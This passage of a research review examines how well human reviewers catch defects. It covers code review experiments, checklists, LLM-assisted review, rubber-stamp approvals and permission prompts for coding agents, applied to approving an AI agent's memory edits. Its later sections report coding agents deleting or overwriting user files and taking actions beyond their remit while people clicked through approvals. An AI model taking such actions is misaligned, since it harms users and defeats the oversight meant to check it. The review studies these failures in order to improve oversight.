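Two 2026 papers by Rahman, Codabux and Roy also study file order. They share a set of 182 software projects and long passages of text, but they are separate studies with different data. *Breaking the Alphabet* surveyed 1,355 developers. Only 10.2% considered alphabetical order the best, and 63.9% were concerned that it might make them miss bugs. The survey recorded opinions and did not measure missed bugs. *Does Order Matter?* looked for missed bugs in the history of 330,343 pull requests. It also summarizes the survey, so the survey's results should count only once.

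In the historical data, a file's position in a pull request had almost no correlation with bugs (0.02). Rahman and colleagues counted a file as buggy if the next pull request that changed it included a bug fix to that file. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position were buggy, compared with 61.5% in thirtieth position. Only a very large pull request has a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes position with size. The measure is also crude, because it counts more than half of all files as buggy and the later fix may be for a fault unrelated to the earlier change.

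The same data seem to contradict Baum and colleagues' result on change size. More than 60% of files in pull requests of two or three files were buggy, compared with 35.1% in pull requests of ten files and over 59% in those of 20 or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Another possibility is that developers split their work into tiny changes when they repeatedly repair the same troublesome files. These percentages don't show what share of the defects reviewers caught, so they are weak evidence against an experiment that measured that share.

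Based on this evidence, lessons near the end of a memory edit should get less attention. It is less certain that the reviewer will miss more defects there, because the effect was clear for only one of two planted defects. Twelve short lessons may also fit on one or two screens, where position should matter less than in five files of code. An easy remedy is for the software to start with the changes that would do the most harm if wrong, such as those that affect refunds, instead of sorting alphabetically by file name.

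Grouping related changes might also help. Baum and colleagues tested this in their large reviews by showing the parts of each change in either a sensible order or a deliberately bad one. The median reviewer found 10.1 defects an hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but reviewers varied so much that the difference could well be due to chance. Placing lessons 4 and 11 together, since both are about refunds, would take no extra effort, but there is no firm evidence that it would help the manager spot the problem.

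### One, two or four reviewers

A company that worries about missed defects could ask a second person to review each memory edit. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, varied the number of reviewers on a live project at Lucent Technologies to build a compiler for the company's telephone switching software. The team carried out 88 inspections over 18 months. For each one, the researchers randomly chose both the number of reviewers (one, two or four) and the reviewers themselves, from a pool of 11 experienced developers. The reviewers read about 300 lines of code alone and then met with its author. Some code went through two sessions with different reviewers.

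According to the paper's abstract, none of these variations significantly affected how well the inspections detected defects. The detailed results, however, show that inspections with one reviewer did worse than those with two or four, which did equally well. The researchers had promised the developers they would stop any arrangement that put the product at risk, and they dropped single-reviewer inspections after only seven.

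Porter and colleagues compared defect density, as SmartBear did at Cisco. The measure is more reliable here because they assigned code to review arrangements at random, so no arrangement should have received much cleaner code than the others. But only seven inspections had a single reviewer, so chance could still have affected the results.

Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, applied a statistical model to the same 88 inspections. Once they allowed for the size of the code, its function and the presence of two particular reviewers, the number of reviewers per session made no significant difference. This is weak evidence that one reader is as good as two, because 23 of the 30 inspections that the model treats as having one reviewer had a second session in which another person read the same code.

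Single reviewers may also have done poorly because Reviewer F, one of two reviewers whose presence went with more defects found, was by chance never assigned to a single-reviewer inspection. The size of the code and the presence of these two people were the strongest predictors in the model, ahead of how the researchers arranged the inspection.

Surprisingly, four reviewers did no better than two. If each reviewer independently found 35% of the defects, two would find 58% and four would find 82%. In the inspections, individual reviewers prepared about equally well in both group sizes and rarely found the same defects. However, groups of four dismissed more of the reported problems at the meeting, and Porter and colleagues suspect that some of those problems were real.

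Two reviewers who each find half of ten defects should have two or three in common. In these inspections, the typical overlap was zero, so most of the defects the second reviewer found were new. Reviewers may have found only a small part of what was there, or they may have looked for different things. The small number of defects also made overlap less likely.

A second reader is therefore probably worth having for memory edits that could do serious harm, but a third and a fourth may add little. This is only a reasonable bet, because the evidence against using a single reviewer comes from seven inspections in one team. Choosing the right reviewer may help more than adding another. In the invented edit, a colleague who wrote the refund policy would probably notice lesson 11, while a second support manager might miss it for the same reason as the first.

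### When most edits are clean

All the detection rates so far come from reviews with many defects to find. In visual search experiments, people look for a target in a cluttered picture, as an airport screener looks for a weapon in a bag X-ray. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. One plausible reason is that people who almost never find anything learn to stop looking sooner.

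If the same happens in reviewing, experiments with planted defects overstate how well people do in ordinary work. Baum and colleagues added defects to their code changes, raising the number of known defects from one to nine in change A and from two to ten in change B. One participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". Finding the first few defects may have encouraged people to keep looking. The participants also knew they were in an experiment, and those who found more defects per hour than average had a chance to win 200 euros. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their changes contained more defects than industry code usually does, and call for research on whether this distorts the results.

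The file-order experiment by Fregnan and colleagues is closer to ordinary work, with two defects in five files and no warning to look for them. Participants still found 48% of the defects, but this rate can't be compared with the other experiment's because the code and defects were different. Each participant also did only one review, which contained defects, so they had no chance to get used to finding nothing during the experiment.

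Suppose a support manager reviews edits to an agent's memory. Each edit contains twelve lessons, and one lesson in 50 is defective. If the defects fall at random, only about one edit in five contains a defect. She would correctly approve most edits without changes, and after a few months she might read the next edit faster than she read the first.

This would probably lower her detection rate, but we can't estimate by how much from the visual search results. Checking a sentence about refunds is a different task from scanning a picture for a shape, and none of the code review experiments here varied how rare the defects were. A direct test would give reviewers a long run of memory edits with defects planted in only a few.

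## Experiments on checklists and guided reading

Telling a reviewer what to look for is one way to keep her alert when most edits are clean. A checklist might help by directing her attention to something she would otherwise miss, by making her work with the text instead of only reading it, or by reducing how much she has to keep in mind. The best product design depends on which of these happens. If directing attention is enough, one sentence above the diff could do as much as a page of questions. If she needs to work with the text, the product has to give her a task. If she has too much to keep in mind, it has to split the edit into small steps.

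### Requirements documents

Several early experiments used requirements documents, which describe what a program should do. These documents are mostly ordinary prose, so they are closer to an agent's lessons than code is. In unguided, or "ad hoc", reading, reviewers receive the document and no advice. With a checklist, they answer a list of questions about the document. With a scenario, they follow a procedure for finding one class of defect, and each member of a team can use a different scenario.

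In 1995, Porter, Votta and Basili compared reviewers who used scenarios, checklists or no guidance. According to Akinola and Osofisan's *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist-based and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques* (2009), reviewers with scenarios found defects at a higher rate than the other two groups, and reviewers with checklists did no better than those without guidance. Lanubile and Visaggio (2000) also found no difference between teams with and without a checklist in the share of defects they found.

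Scenarios may have helped because their procedure made people work with the text, or because the division of labour kept team members from all looking for the same things. A company with a single support manager would gain only from the procedure.

Basili and colleagues (1996) studied a related technique, perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer takes the viewpoint of someone who will depend on the document, such as a user, designer or tester. A reviewer reading as a tester might write test cases from it. For lesson 7 of the invented memory edit, the manager could write down what the agent should tell a customer on the new plan who wants to cancel. If she knows that the two plans differ, she would almost certainly notice that the new wording gives the wrong answer.

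Later experiments did not consistently confirm the advantage of such techniques. According to Akinola and Osofisan, in an experiment with design diagrams, checklists had a detection rate of 70% and perspective-based reading 69%, although the checklists took longer. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) cite two 2004 studies in which a set procedure beat a checklist and two others, from 2004 and 2009, that did not support that advantage. They add that reviewers seem to accept checklists more readily than scenarios.

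Akinola and Osofisan also cite reports of inspections that found between 20% and 93% of the defects present. That range is so wide that the document, the defects and the readers probably matter more than the reading technique. On this evidence, a reading procedure sometimes helps people find defects in prose, but a plain list of questions has shown no clear advantage over unguided reading.

### Twenty students with and without a checklist

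Akinola and Osofisan ran their own comparison on code. Twenty final-year computer science students in Nigeria, none of whom had inspected code before, looked for 18 planted errors in a program of 156 lines that did calculations with matrices. Ten of them had a checklist on the screen. The published table of individual results gives these averages:

| | Unguided | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 10 | 10 |
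| Mean defects found, out of 18 | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Detection effectiveness | 46% | 33% |
| Mean time | 59 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Defects found per hour | 8.3 | 8.6 |

Akinola and Osofisan report lower effectiveness with the checklist, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.267). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the checklist had no effect. They sorted each group into imaginary teams of one, two, three and four people, averaged the scores within each team, and compared four averages with four instead of comparing the twenty students directly. This discards most of the information and gives the one-person team as much weight as the team of four. The same kind of test on the twenty individual scores gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the students with the checklist probably did worse.

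Both groups found defects at almost the same rate per hour, but the students with the checklist stopped 17 minutes earlier on average, which may explain why they found fewer. They may have felt finished once they had answered the last question, but this is only a guess. One class of beginners also can't show that checklists do harm in general. In two other experiments, both cited in the study of security reviews described next, students did better with checklists, and in one of them they also raised half as many false alarms.

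### An instruction to look for security flaws

Reviewers who receive a checklist also learn what kind of problem the organizers care about, and that knowledge alone might help them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) separated this effect from that of the checklist itself in an online experiment with 150 participants, most of them professional developers. The participants reviewed 160 lines of code for registering website users, which contained two security flaws. When a database error occurred, the program copied the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

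One group received no special instructions. The other three learned that the researchers were interested in security and read a definition of a security vulnerability. Two of these groups also had to work through a checklist. One used a general list of 22 questions, including one relevant to each flaw. The other used a tailored list that kept only the seven questions that applied to this code.

| | No special instructions | Security instruction | Instruction and 22 questions | Instruction and 7 questions |
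|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 33 | 41 | 35 | 41 |
| Found the logged password | 1 (3%) | 19 (46%) | 16 (46%) | 19 (46%) |
| Found the use of MD5 | 7 (21%) | 25 (61%) | 20 (57%) | 28 (68%) |

The instruction made a large difference, and neither checklist added anything measurable. The paper's abstract states that the instruction made detection eight times as probable, but that figure is an odds ratio, as in the experiment on file order. The share of reviewers who found the flaw was about 15 times as high in the other three groups as in the control group for the logged password, and three times as high for MD5. (The paper prints 61% for the last figure in the table, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

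The checklist result is less certain than the instruction result. With about 40 people per group, a real difference of 15 or even 20 percentage points could easily go unnoticed. A tailored list may therefore help somewhat, but it would have to help much less than the instruction did.

The participants' explanations fit the idea that attention was the main obstacle. In the group without instructions, the most common reason participants gave for missing the logged password was that they had concentrated on something other than security. Three people said finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility. A support manager might likewise read a memory edit for tone and clarity because nobody has told her she is also responsible for checking changes to the refund rules.

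Some reviewers lacked knowledge that neither an instruction nor a checklist gave them. One participant with a checklist considered MD5 during the review and judged it a good choice. Others looked it up after seeing the subject on the checklist. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 thought it had helped them, but the checklist groups did no better than the group with only the instruction.

Each participant saw the instruction once, just before a single review. If the same sentence appeared above every memory edit for a year, it might lose much of its effect. The experiment also can't show whether concentrating on security made reviewers miss other faults, because the researchers had removed those faults from the code.

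### Step-by-step guidance and mental load

Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues tested whether guidance works by reducing mental load. They reused the web tool and the three jEdit changes from the experiment by Baum and colleagues. The participants were 70 developers at an outsourcing company in India, and the analysis included 67 of them. The researchers randomly assigned them to review without guidance, with a checklist of 18 questions, or with a guided version of the same checklist. In the guided version, the software highlighted one piece of code at a time, showed only the questions that applied to it, and didn't move on until the reviewer had ticked them off.

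The participants found very few defects under any condition. On average they found 12.5% of the defects in the small change, 7.5% in change A and 2.4% in change B, compared with 59%, 35% and 35% in the earlier experiment. Change B contained ten defects, so this is about one defect found for every four reviewers. About 72% of the participants didn't regularly review code, and 39 had already worked more than eight hours that day. They also did poorly on questions about what the code did, so many of them probably hadn't understood it well enough for any checklist to help.

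Reviewers found so few defects that the comparison between conditions provides little evidence. The guided checklist was associated with higher effectiveness in the small change, but not after the researchers adjusted for stress, working hours and reviewing time. In change A, the guided group did slightly worse, if anything. The ordinary checklist was associated with better results in change B. The researchers made twelve comparisons (two kinds of checklist, three changes and two measures of performance) and counted p-values below 0.1 as evidence, so about one such result would be likely by chance alone.

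The results on mental load are mixed too. After each review, participants rated how demanding the task had been and how much effort they had put in. The ordinary checklist was associated with lower ratings in change B, where it also seemed to improve performance, as the theory predicts. But in the small change, people who reported a higher load found more defects. Since the ratings combine difficulty and effort, a high score can come from trying hard as well as from being overwhelmed. A product that makes review feel easier therefore won't necessarily make it more thorough.

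People who used the guided checklist also took about half an hour longer on average to complete the experiment. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues suspect that the checklist took away too much freedom in the larger changes. *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) offers some support for this view. It reports that expert reviewers used opportunistic strategies to understand and evaluate real changes. Software that dictates the order of review would interfere with those strategies, though watching experts doesn't establish that their way of reading finds more defects.

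### A comment from an earlier reviewer

Any prompt that directs attention to one problem could draw it away from others. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested this with 85 participants, most of them programmers, who each reviewed one of two code changes. Each change contained three bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half the participants saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The researchers then checked who found the remaining two bugs.

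In the first change, the comment was about a missing check on a function's input. The program would crash if another part of it passed in an empty value. Reviewers seldom look for this because they assume the other part has handled it.

| | With the comment | Without the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Found the second missing check | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Found the bug of the other type | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |

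The comment strongly increased the chance of finding another bug of the same type. In the second change, where it pointed out a type of bug that reviewers normally look for, it made no significant difference to whether they found either of the remaining bugs. Spadini and colleagues conclude that comments remind reviewers of things they would otherwise overlook and don't distract them from the rest.

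The evidence that comments don't distract reviewers is weaker. In the first change, reviewers who saw the comment were 16 percentage points less likely to find the bug of the other type. With only 38 people, this difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a drop of 40 points.

In the invented memory edit, suppose a colleague has noted that lesson 7 lost the words "for accounts on the old plan". The manager might then look for lost conditions in the other eleven lessons, which she would not otherwise have thought to do. A note about the wrong refund period in lesson 4 would probably help less, since people check numbers anyway.

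### A language model's review first

Software companies now often have a language model review a change before a person does, and a product could do the same with memory edits. Little evidence from before 2020 shows how automated help affects the human reviewer. Most of the evaluations of code review tools that Davila and Nunes surveyed had no human participants.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, did test this with people. They had 29 developers review small programs with between one and seven planted problems each. For some reviews the developers started from nothing, and for others they started from a review by GPT-4, which they could edit, shorten or extend. In a third condition, they received a review that correctly listed every planted problem. The researchers had written it themselves but presented it as a model's work. The analysis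 covers 24 reviews per condition:

| | No review supplied | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean issues in the supplied review | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Mean number of these that reviewers kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Mean issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Median share of planted problems found | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines that received comments | 484 | 371 | 407 |

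Reviewers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues than those who started from nothing, but no larger a share of the planted problems. They added about 4.7 issues of their own (the total minus those they kept from GPT-4), compared with 7.7 for those who started from nothing. They also tended to comment on the lines GPT-4 had singled out. Two outside developers rated GPT-4's additional issues as less serious on average than the planted ones. The problems GPT-4 missed included a critical bug that made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

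GPT-4's reviews covered 42% of the planted problems on average. If the developers had kept all of those and found half of the rest, the same share they found without help, a rough estimate is that they would have reached 71%. They reached 50%. The shortfall may partly be because the problems GPT-4 missed were also harder for people to find. Most of the planted problems concerned maintainability, so the figures may not hold for defects that change how a program behaves.

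The supplied reviews didn't save time either, even when they were complete, because the developers still had to understand each comment and compare it with the code. They also didn't make the developers more confident in their reviews.

Current models would probably miss fewer problems than GPT-4 did, so people using them would be closer to the condition in which reviewers received a complete review. Reviewers in that condition kept nearly everything they were given. This worked well because every comment was correct, so it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong one. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares comments by a later version of GPT-4 with those of human reviewers, but doesn't measure how such comments affect the person who reads them.

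The results of Tufano and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Spadini and colleagues, possibly because the prompts were very different. A reviewer given one comment still has nearly all of the work to do, but a page with nine comments can look like a finished review.

If a model flags lessons 4 and 7 in a memory edit, the manager may fix both without looking closely at lesson 11. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the person has submitted their own comments. They didn't test this order, but it would at least let the manager find what she can by herself. The model's comments would then give her a reason to look again at the lessons she had passed.

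### Which features of a checklist have support

The experiments best support naming a kind of problem that reviewers tend to neglect. The security instruction and the comment about missing checks both did this, with large effects. A question such as "Is the inspected artifact correct?", which Akinola and Osofisan give as an example of a common weakness, names no particular kind of problem. There is less support for being more specific, since the seven tailored questions did no better than the general instruction to look for security flaws. For memory edits, it may be enough to tell the reviewer to look for lost conditions and changes to the agent's goals.

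The advice to keep checklists short, usually to one page or about 25 questions, is based mostly on custom. Braz and colleagues saw no clear gain from cutting 22 questions to seven. A shorter list does, however, leave more time for each question. If the manager has six minutes to review twelve lessons, she has about four seconds per answer with seven questions per lesson, and less than a second and a half with 22.

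It also makes sense to ask only questions that the reviewer can answer from the diff or from a source named in the question. None of these experiments varied this feature, so the support is indirect and comes from the developers who missed the MD5 flaw because they didn't know the method was unsafe. Asking whether lesson 11 agrees with company policy would help the manager only if she knows the policy or opens the file, and a link in the question would make the file easier to open.

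None of these experiments supports requiring the reviewer to tick every box. The software in the security experiment warned people about unanswered questions, yet a few still read the list only after finishing their review, or ignored it. There is little support for requiring a fixed order, which added half an hour in the experiment by Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues. The experiments with scenarios give somewhat better support for setting the reviewer a small task, such as writing down how the agent should answer a particular customer, but later studies disagree.

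Checklists also tend to reflect past mistakes. Akinola and Osofisan warn that reviewers may miss whole classes of defects that nobody has found before. If a company writes its checklist after an incident with refunds, its questions will cover refunds, but the next bad lesson may be about something else. The manager could therefore read the edit first without the list and then again with it, although none of these experiments tested this.

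## Approval without scrutiny: project records, surveys and interviews

A checklist doesn't help if a support manager approves a memory edit without examining it, which programmers call rubber-stamping. This is hard to detect afterwards because most logs record only who approved a change, when, and with what comments.

Suppose three managers approve the same edit without comment. Carla compares each lesson with the old text, opens the policy file and finds nothing to correct. David has a meeting in two minutes and skims the page. Elif hasn't found a mistake in the last forty edits, so she clicks the button out of habit. The log shows the same entry for all three, but only Carla really checked the edit. David needs more time, and Elif probably wouldn't use it.

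The time each of them took is only a rough guide to how carefully they read the edit. Carla may need just a minute if she already read the lessons in the conversations that produced them, and Elif may leave the page open over lunch. Someone who approves a long edit three seconds after opening it didn't read it, but few cases are that clear.

The company could learn more by planting a wrong lesson in an edit now and then. One missed lesson would prove little, because careful reviewers miss a lot too. But if a careful reviewer catches half of the planted lessons, she has only a 3% chance of missing five in a row.

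### What project records count

Researchers who work with old project records have to use substitutes for attention. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do code review measures explain the incidence of post-release defects?*, used several, including these three:

| Measure | What it counts | Careful work that it includes | Careless work that it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes without discussion | Changes merged without any discussion comments | A thorough review that found nothing wrong | A quick skim that led to one remark about spelling |
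| Rushed reviews | Reviews that finished faster than 200 lines an hour | A fast approval by someone who already knew the code | An unread change that waited overnight for approval |
| Self-approved changes | Changes that only their author approved | An author's thorough second look | An unread approval by a colleague |

Like the Cisco figures, the 200-line limit also works badly for short lessons. The support manager's six-minute review would not count as rushed.

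Counting approvals that say only "looks good to me" has a different problem, because what the phrase indicates depends on how a project records approval. Krutauz and colleagues describe how reviewers in the Google Chrome project approve a change by replying with the keyword "lgtm", short for those words. A bare "lgtm" is therefore the normal form of approval there, and it may follow several rounds of corrections. In a project where reviewers approve with a button, the same words would be an optional remark.

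In *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*, Doğan and Tüzün looked for signs of bad reviewing practice, or "smells", in 226,292 reviews from eight open-source projects. They chose the smells using published advice and a survey of 32 practitioners. They found smells in every project, at varying rates. A smell is a reason to look more closely at a review, so the share of reviews with smells doesn't measure how often changes went unread.

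### Thin review and later defects

If approval without scrutiny does harm, software that received little review should have more defects after release. McIntosh and colleagues reported this pattern in a 2016 study of several open-source projects, mainly Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Parts of the software tended to have more defects after release if they had low review coverage (the share of changes that anyone reviewed) or low participation (which includes how much reviewers discussed a change and how fast they approved it).

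Krutauz and colleagues repeated the analysis with the original data for two releases of Qt and then applied it to six releases of Chrome. They treated each directory of code as one component and counted the defects that people reported between one release and the next. Their statistical model predicted this number from the size of the component, its earlier defects, the amount of recent change, the number of authors and a set of review measures. They then took the review measures out to see how much worse the predictions became:

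| Release | Fit with review measures | Fit without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Qt 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Chrome 39 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Chrome 40 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Chrome 41 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Chrome 42 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Chrome 43 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Chrome 44 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The fit is an adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in defects that the model accounts for. Removing the review measures lowered it by at most 0.02, so the review records added almost nothing to what a component's size and history already predicted about its later defects.

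The effects of individual review measures were also unstable. In the original model for Qt 5.1, rushed reviews were among the strongest predictors of defects, and changes without discussion had no significant effect. The replication, using the same data, found the reverse. Many of the measures are correlated, so researchers have to discard some before fitting the model, and a slightly different choice can change which of the rest seem to matter. Krutauz and colleagues discussed the results with McIntosh, who did not expect review measures to explain more than the traditional ones.

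To avoid this choice, Krutauz and colleagues also used Bayesian networks. A program builds a diagram from the data, with arrows connecting related measures. A measure with an arrow directly to defects helps predict them even when the other measures are known, while a measure connected to defects only through another one doesn't improve the prediction once that other measure is known.

In the combined network for both projects, three measures had direct links to defects: earlier defects, size, and the number of minor authors (people who had made less than 5% of the changes to a component). Review measures were linked to defects only indirectly.

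Two networks for single releases did have a direct link between review and defects. In Qt 5.0, 42.3% of the components with two or more undiscussed changes had a defect after release, compared with 5.6% of those with none. The lack of discussion may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison uses the number of undiscussed changes and not their share. A component that changes often has more chances to collect both undiscussed changes and defects.

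Such counts can be misleading. In the Chrome 39 network, 69.8% of the components with 36 or more reviews had a defect, compared with 18.3% of those with fewer than ten. Review is very unlikely to have caused those defects, because busy components had more reviews and more defects.

*Analyzing the impact of process smells in code review* found a similar pattern in 244,903 pull requests from four open-source projects. The process smells most likely to occur with reopened bugs were large changes and "ping-pong" reviews, in which a change goes back and forth between author and reviewer. A long exchange is the opposite of rubber-stamping, but it probably also indicates a difficult change. The paper includes the caveat that its results are correlations.

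The replication makes it hard to use the original link as proof that thin review causes defects, but it doesn't show that thin review is harmless. Chrome requires a review of every change, so its records can't show what happens when people skip review. Comments and hours are also poor measures of attention. And if reviewers take more care with code they know to be fragile, careful review will correlate with defects even when it prevents many of them.

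The experiments are better evidence on this point. In the study by Baum and colleagues, participants who spent longer on a review tended to find more defects. A manager who approves an edit without reading it finds none, and the harm depends on how many defects it contained and whether anything else would catch them.

### More changes for the same reviewers

Coding agents increase the number of changes that people have to review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Murphy-Hill and colleagues of Microsoft developers who adopted Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. Adoption was associated with a lasting rise in the number of pull requests each developer merged. The paper also cites a finding that teams merge pull requests with an AI co-author faster than other pull requests, with fewer recorded comments and reviews.

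*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two further studies. Duma and colleagues found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that people who get involved often steer the agent rather than review its code independently. Zhong and others analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The two results are compatible, because many changes may go through unread while those that people discuss take more work.

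A company might judge whether its reviewers are keeping up by its merge rate and its revert rate, the share of merged changes that someone later undoes. Suppose that agents double the number of pull requests at an invented company, which hires no more reviewers:

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Merged | 900 (90%) | 1,800 (90%) |
| Reverted later | 18 (2%) | 36 (2%) |
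| Reviewing time available | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| Reviewing time per pull request | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |

The flat rates show that agents have not filled the company with changes so poor that people reject them or soon revert them. The number of reverts has still doubled, however. The rates are also weak evidence of how well reviewers read the changes, because the merge rate would stay high even if reviewers began to approve everything that looked tidy.

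The revert rate could also stay flat while review got worse, if the submitted code got better. Suppose that 10% of the changes written by people have a serious defect and that reviewers catch half of these, so 5% of all changes go through with a defect. If agents put serious defects into 6.25% of their changes and reviewers catch a fifth of these, 5% still go through with a defect, even though detection effectiveness has dropped from 50% to 20%.

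A revert also requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a change and decide to undo that change instead of writing a fix. Each step is harder for agent memory. If a customer receives a refund that breaks company policy, a support manager may correct the payment without finding out which lesson led the agent to offer it.

A falling merge rate is just as hard to interpret. In a study of 294 open-source repositories, included in the same summary, Afroz and colleagues estimate that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Reviewers may have become stricter, the contributions may have become worse, or people may have had no time to look at them.

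### What reviewers say about code from agents

Reviewers say they are more careful with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* has the same authors and the same numbers of respondents and countries, so the two papers probably report one survey and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

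About 65% of the respondents said that they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less, and 61% said that they required more evidence before approving them. Their answers to some of the matched questions also differed:

| Share of respondents | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Count their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval if they were still uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
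| Would pause the review if ownership was unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, respondents didn't reject a change just because an AI had written it. They were willing to review it if it was limited in scope, was justified by reasons that fit the project, came with more evidence than a passing automated test, and had a responsive person who would maintain the code. Otherwise the reviewer has to work out the reasons, do the testing and find an owner.

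A memory edit from consolidation meets few of these conditions. It may be short, and the model can supply reasons, but nobody has tested the lessons and no human author can answer questions about them. By the respondents' standards, the support manager should be especially reluctant to approve it.

People may not follow the standards they describe in surveys. Questions that compare human and AI work can lead people to report a difference, and careful reviewers may be more willing to fill in a survey about reviewing. *Plausible Is Not Enough* describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as human or AI work made no clear difference to their decisions. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex.

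Other experiments suggest that knowing where code came from can affect behaviour. In a laboratory study of 28 participants by Tang and colleagues, when participants knew that a language model had written the code, they put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better at some tasks. But they had to repair the code, which is hard without understanding it, whereas a reviewer can approve a change she hasn't understood. An eye-tracking study that Salerno and colleagues cite found that developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-generated but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

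A label such as "written by the agent" above a memory edit is therefore unlikely to be enough to make a manager careful. Every edit would carry the same label, so it also wouldn't help the manager tell one edit from another.

### Clicking through permission prompts

Approving a single memory is more like answering a permission prompt than reviewing code. A coding agent stops to ask whether it may run a command or change a file, and the user allows or refuses with one click. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about such prompts between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

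Only 47.7% of those 107 said they read permission requests carefully. About a third skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes turned the prompts off because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

A third of the respondents said they had become less careful over time. The true share may well be higher, because people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness. This decline differs from the tiredness within one session that Baum and colleagues' experiment could detect, because a night's rest wouldn't reverse it. The interviewees linked the decline to familiarity with the agent and to the number of requests.

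Respondents said they still checked some requests more carefully. About 77% did so when the agent requested permission to write or delete something or to gain higher privileges, and 64% did so when they hadn't expected the request. They were more comfortable with requests that seemed limited and low in risk, and 98.1% said they were more likely to allow an agent to only read something.

All these figures are self-reported. Salerno and colleagues also cite a behavioural finding that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. This alone doesn't show that they approve too many, because a perfectly attentive user would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless and useful.

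Recognizing careless approval requires knowing which requests should have been refused. In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarize, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Some participants approved actions one by one, some relied on a model to review them, and others wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked fewer of the excessive actions than either other method, and a person had explicitly approved most of those actions while the agent was running.

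The participants who could write rules mostly chose "ask", which meant they had to decide later. They seem to have wanted control over the agent's actions, but being asked didn't make them refuse the wrong ones. A company that adds an approval step for memory edits could easily make the same mistake of expecting people to refuse wrong edits just because they are asked.

Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. This is a problem for the automatic approval setting in Munirathinam's *memorywire*. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is consistent, so the setting would make her approvals automatic even if she was clicking out of fatigue.

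### Damage to files after approval

Some evidence on careless approval comes from cases where something went wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that studied review conversations) collected 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 are complaints or bug reports on GitHub. In 158 reports, the agent did confirmed harm, such as overwriting source code or deleting a user's documents, and the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses.

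The researchers counted user review as one of the causes in 105 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, a setting known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide sensibly. At least six reports belong to both groups.

We can't tell from these counts how dangerous automatic approval is. Eighty reports are 28% of the total, but nobody knows how many people use the setting or how often it causes no trouble. If more than 28% of all agent sessions used automatic approval, it would be under-represented in the reports. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a small mistake.

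The 80 cases aren't rubber-stamping in the strict sense either, because the users had stopped approving individual actions. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to hundreds of prompts in a session, which fits the interviews. This matters for product design because users who are asked for approval too often may stop reviewing altogether.

The 31 cases with uninformative prompts are more relevant to memory. In one, the prompt showed a routine-looking command to run a setup file but not the file's contents, so reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't have helped. A memory edit shows the full text of every lesson, but not how the lessons will change what the agent does. In the invented edit, the manager can read all of lesson 11 and still not foresee a month of early refunds.

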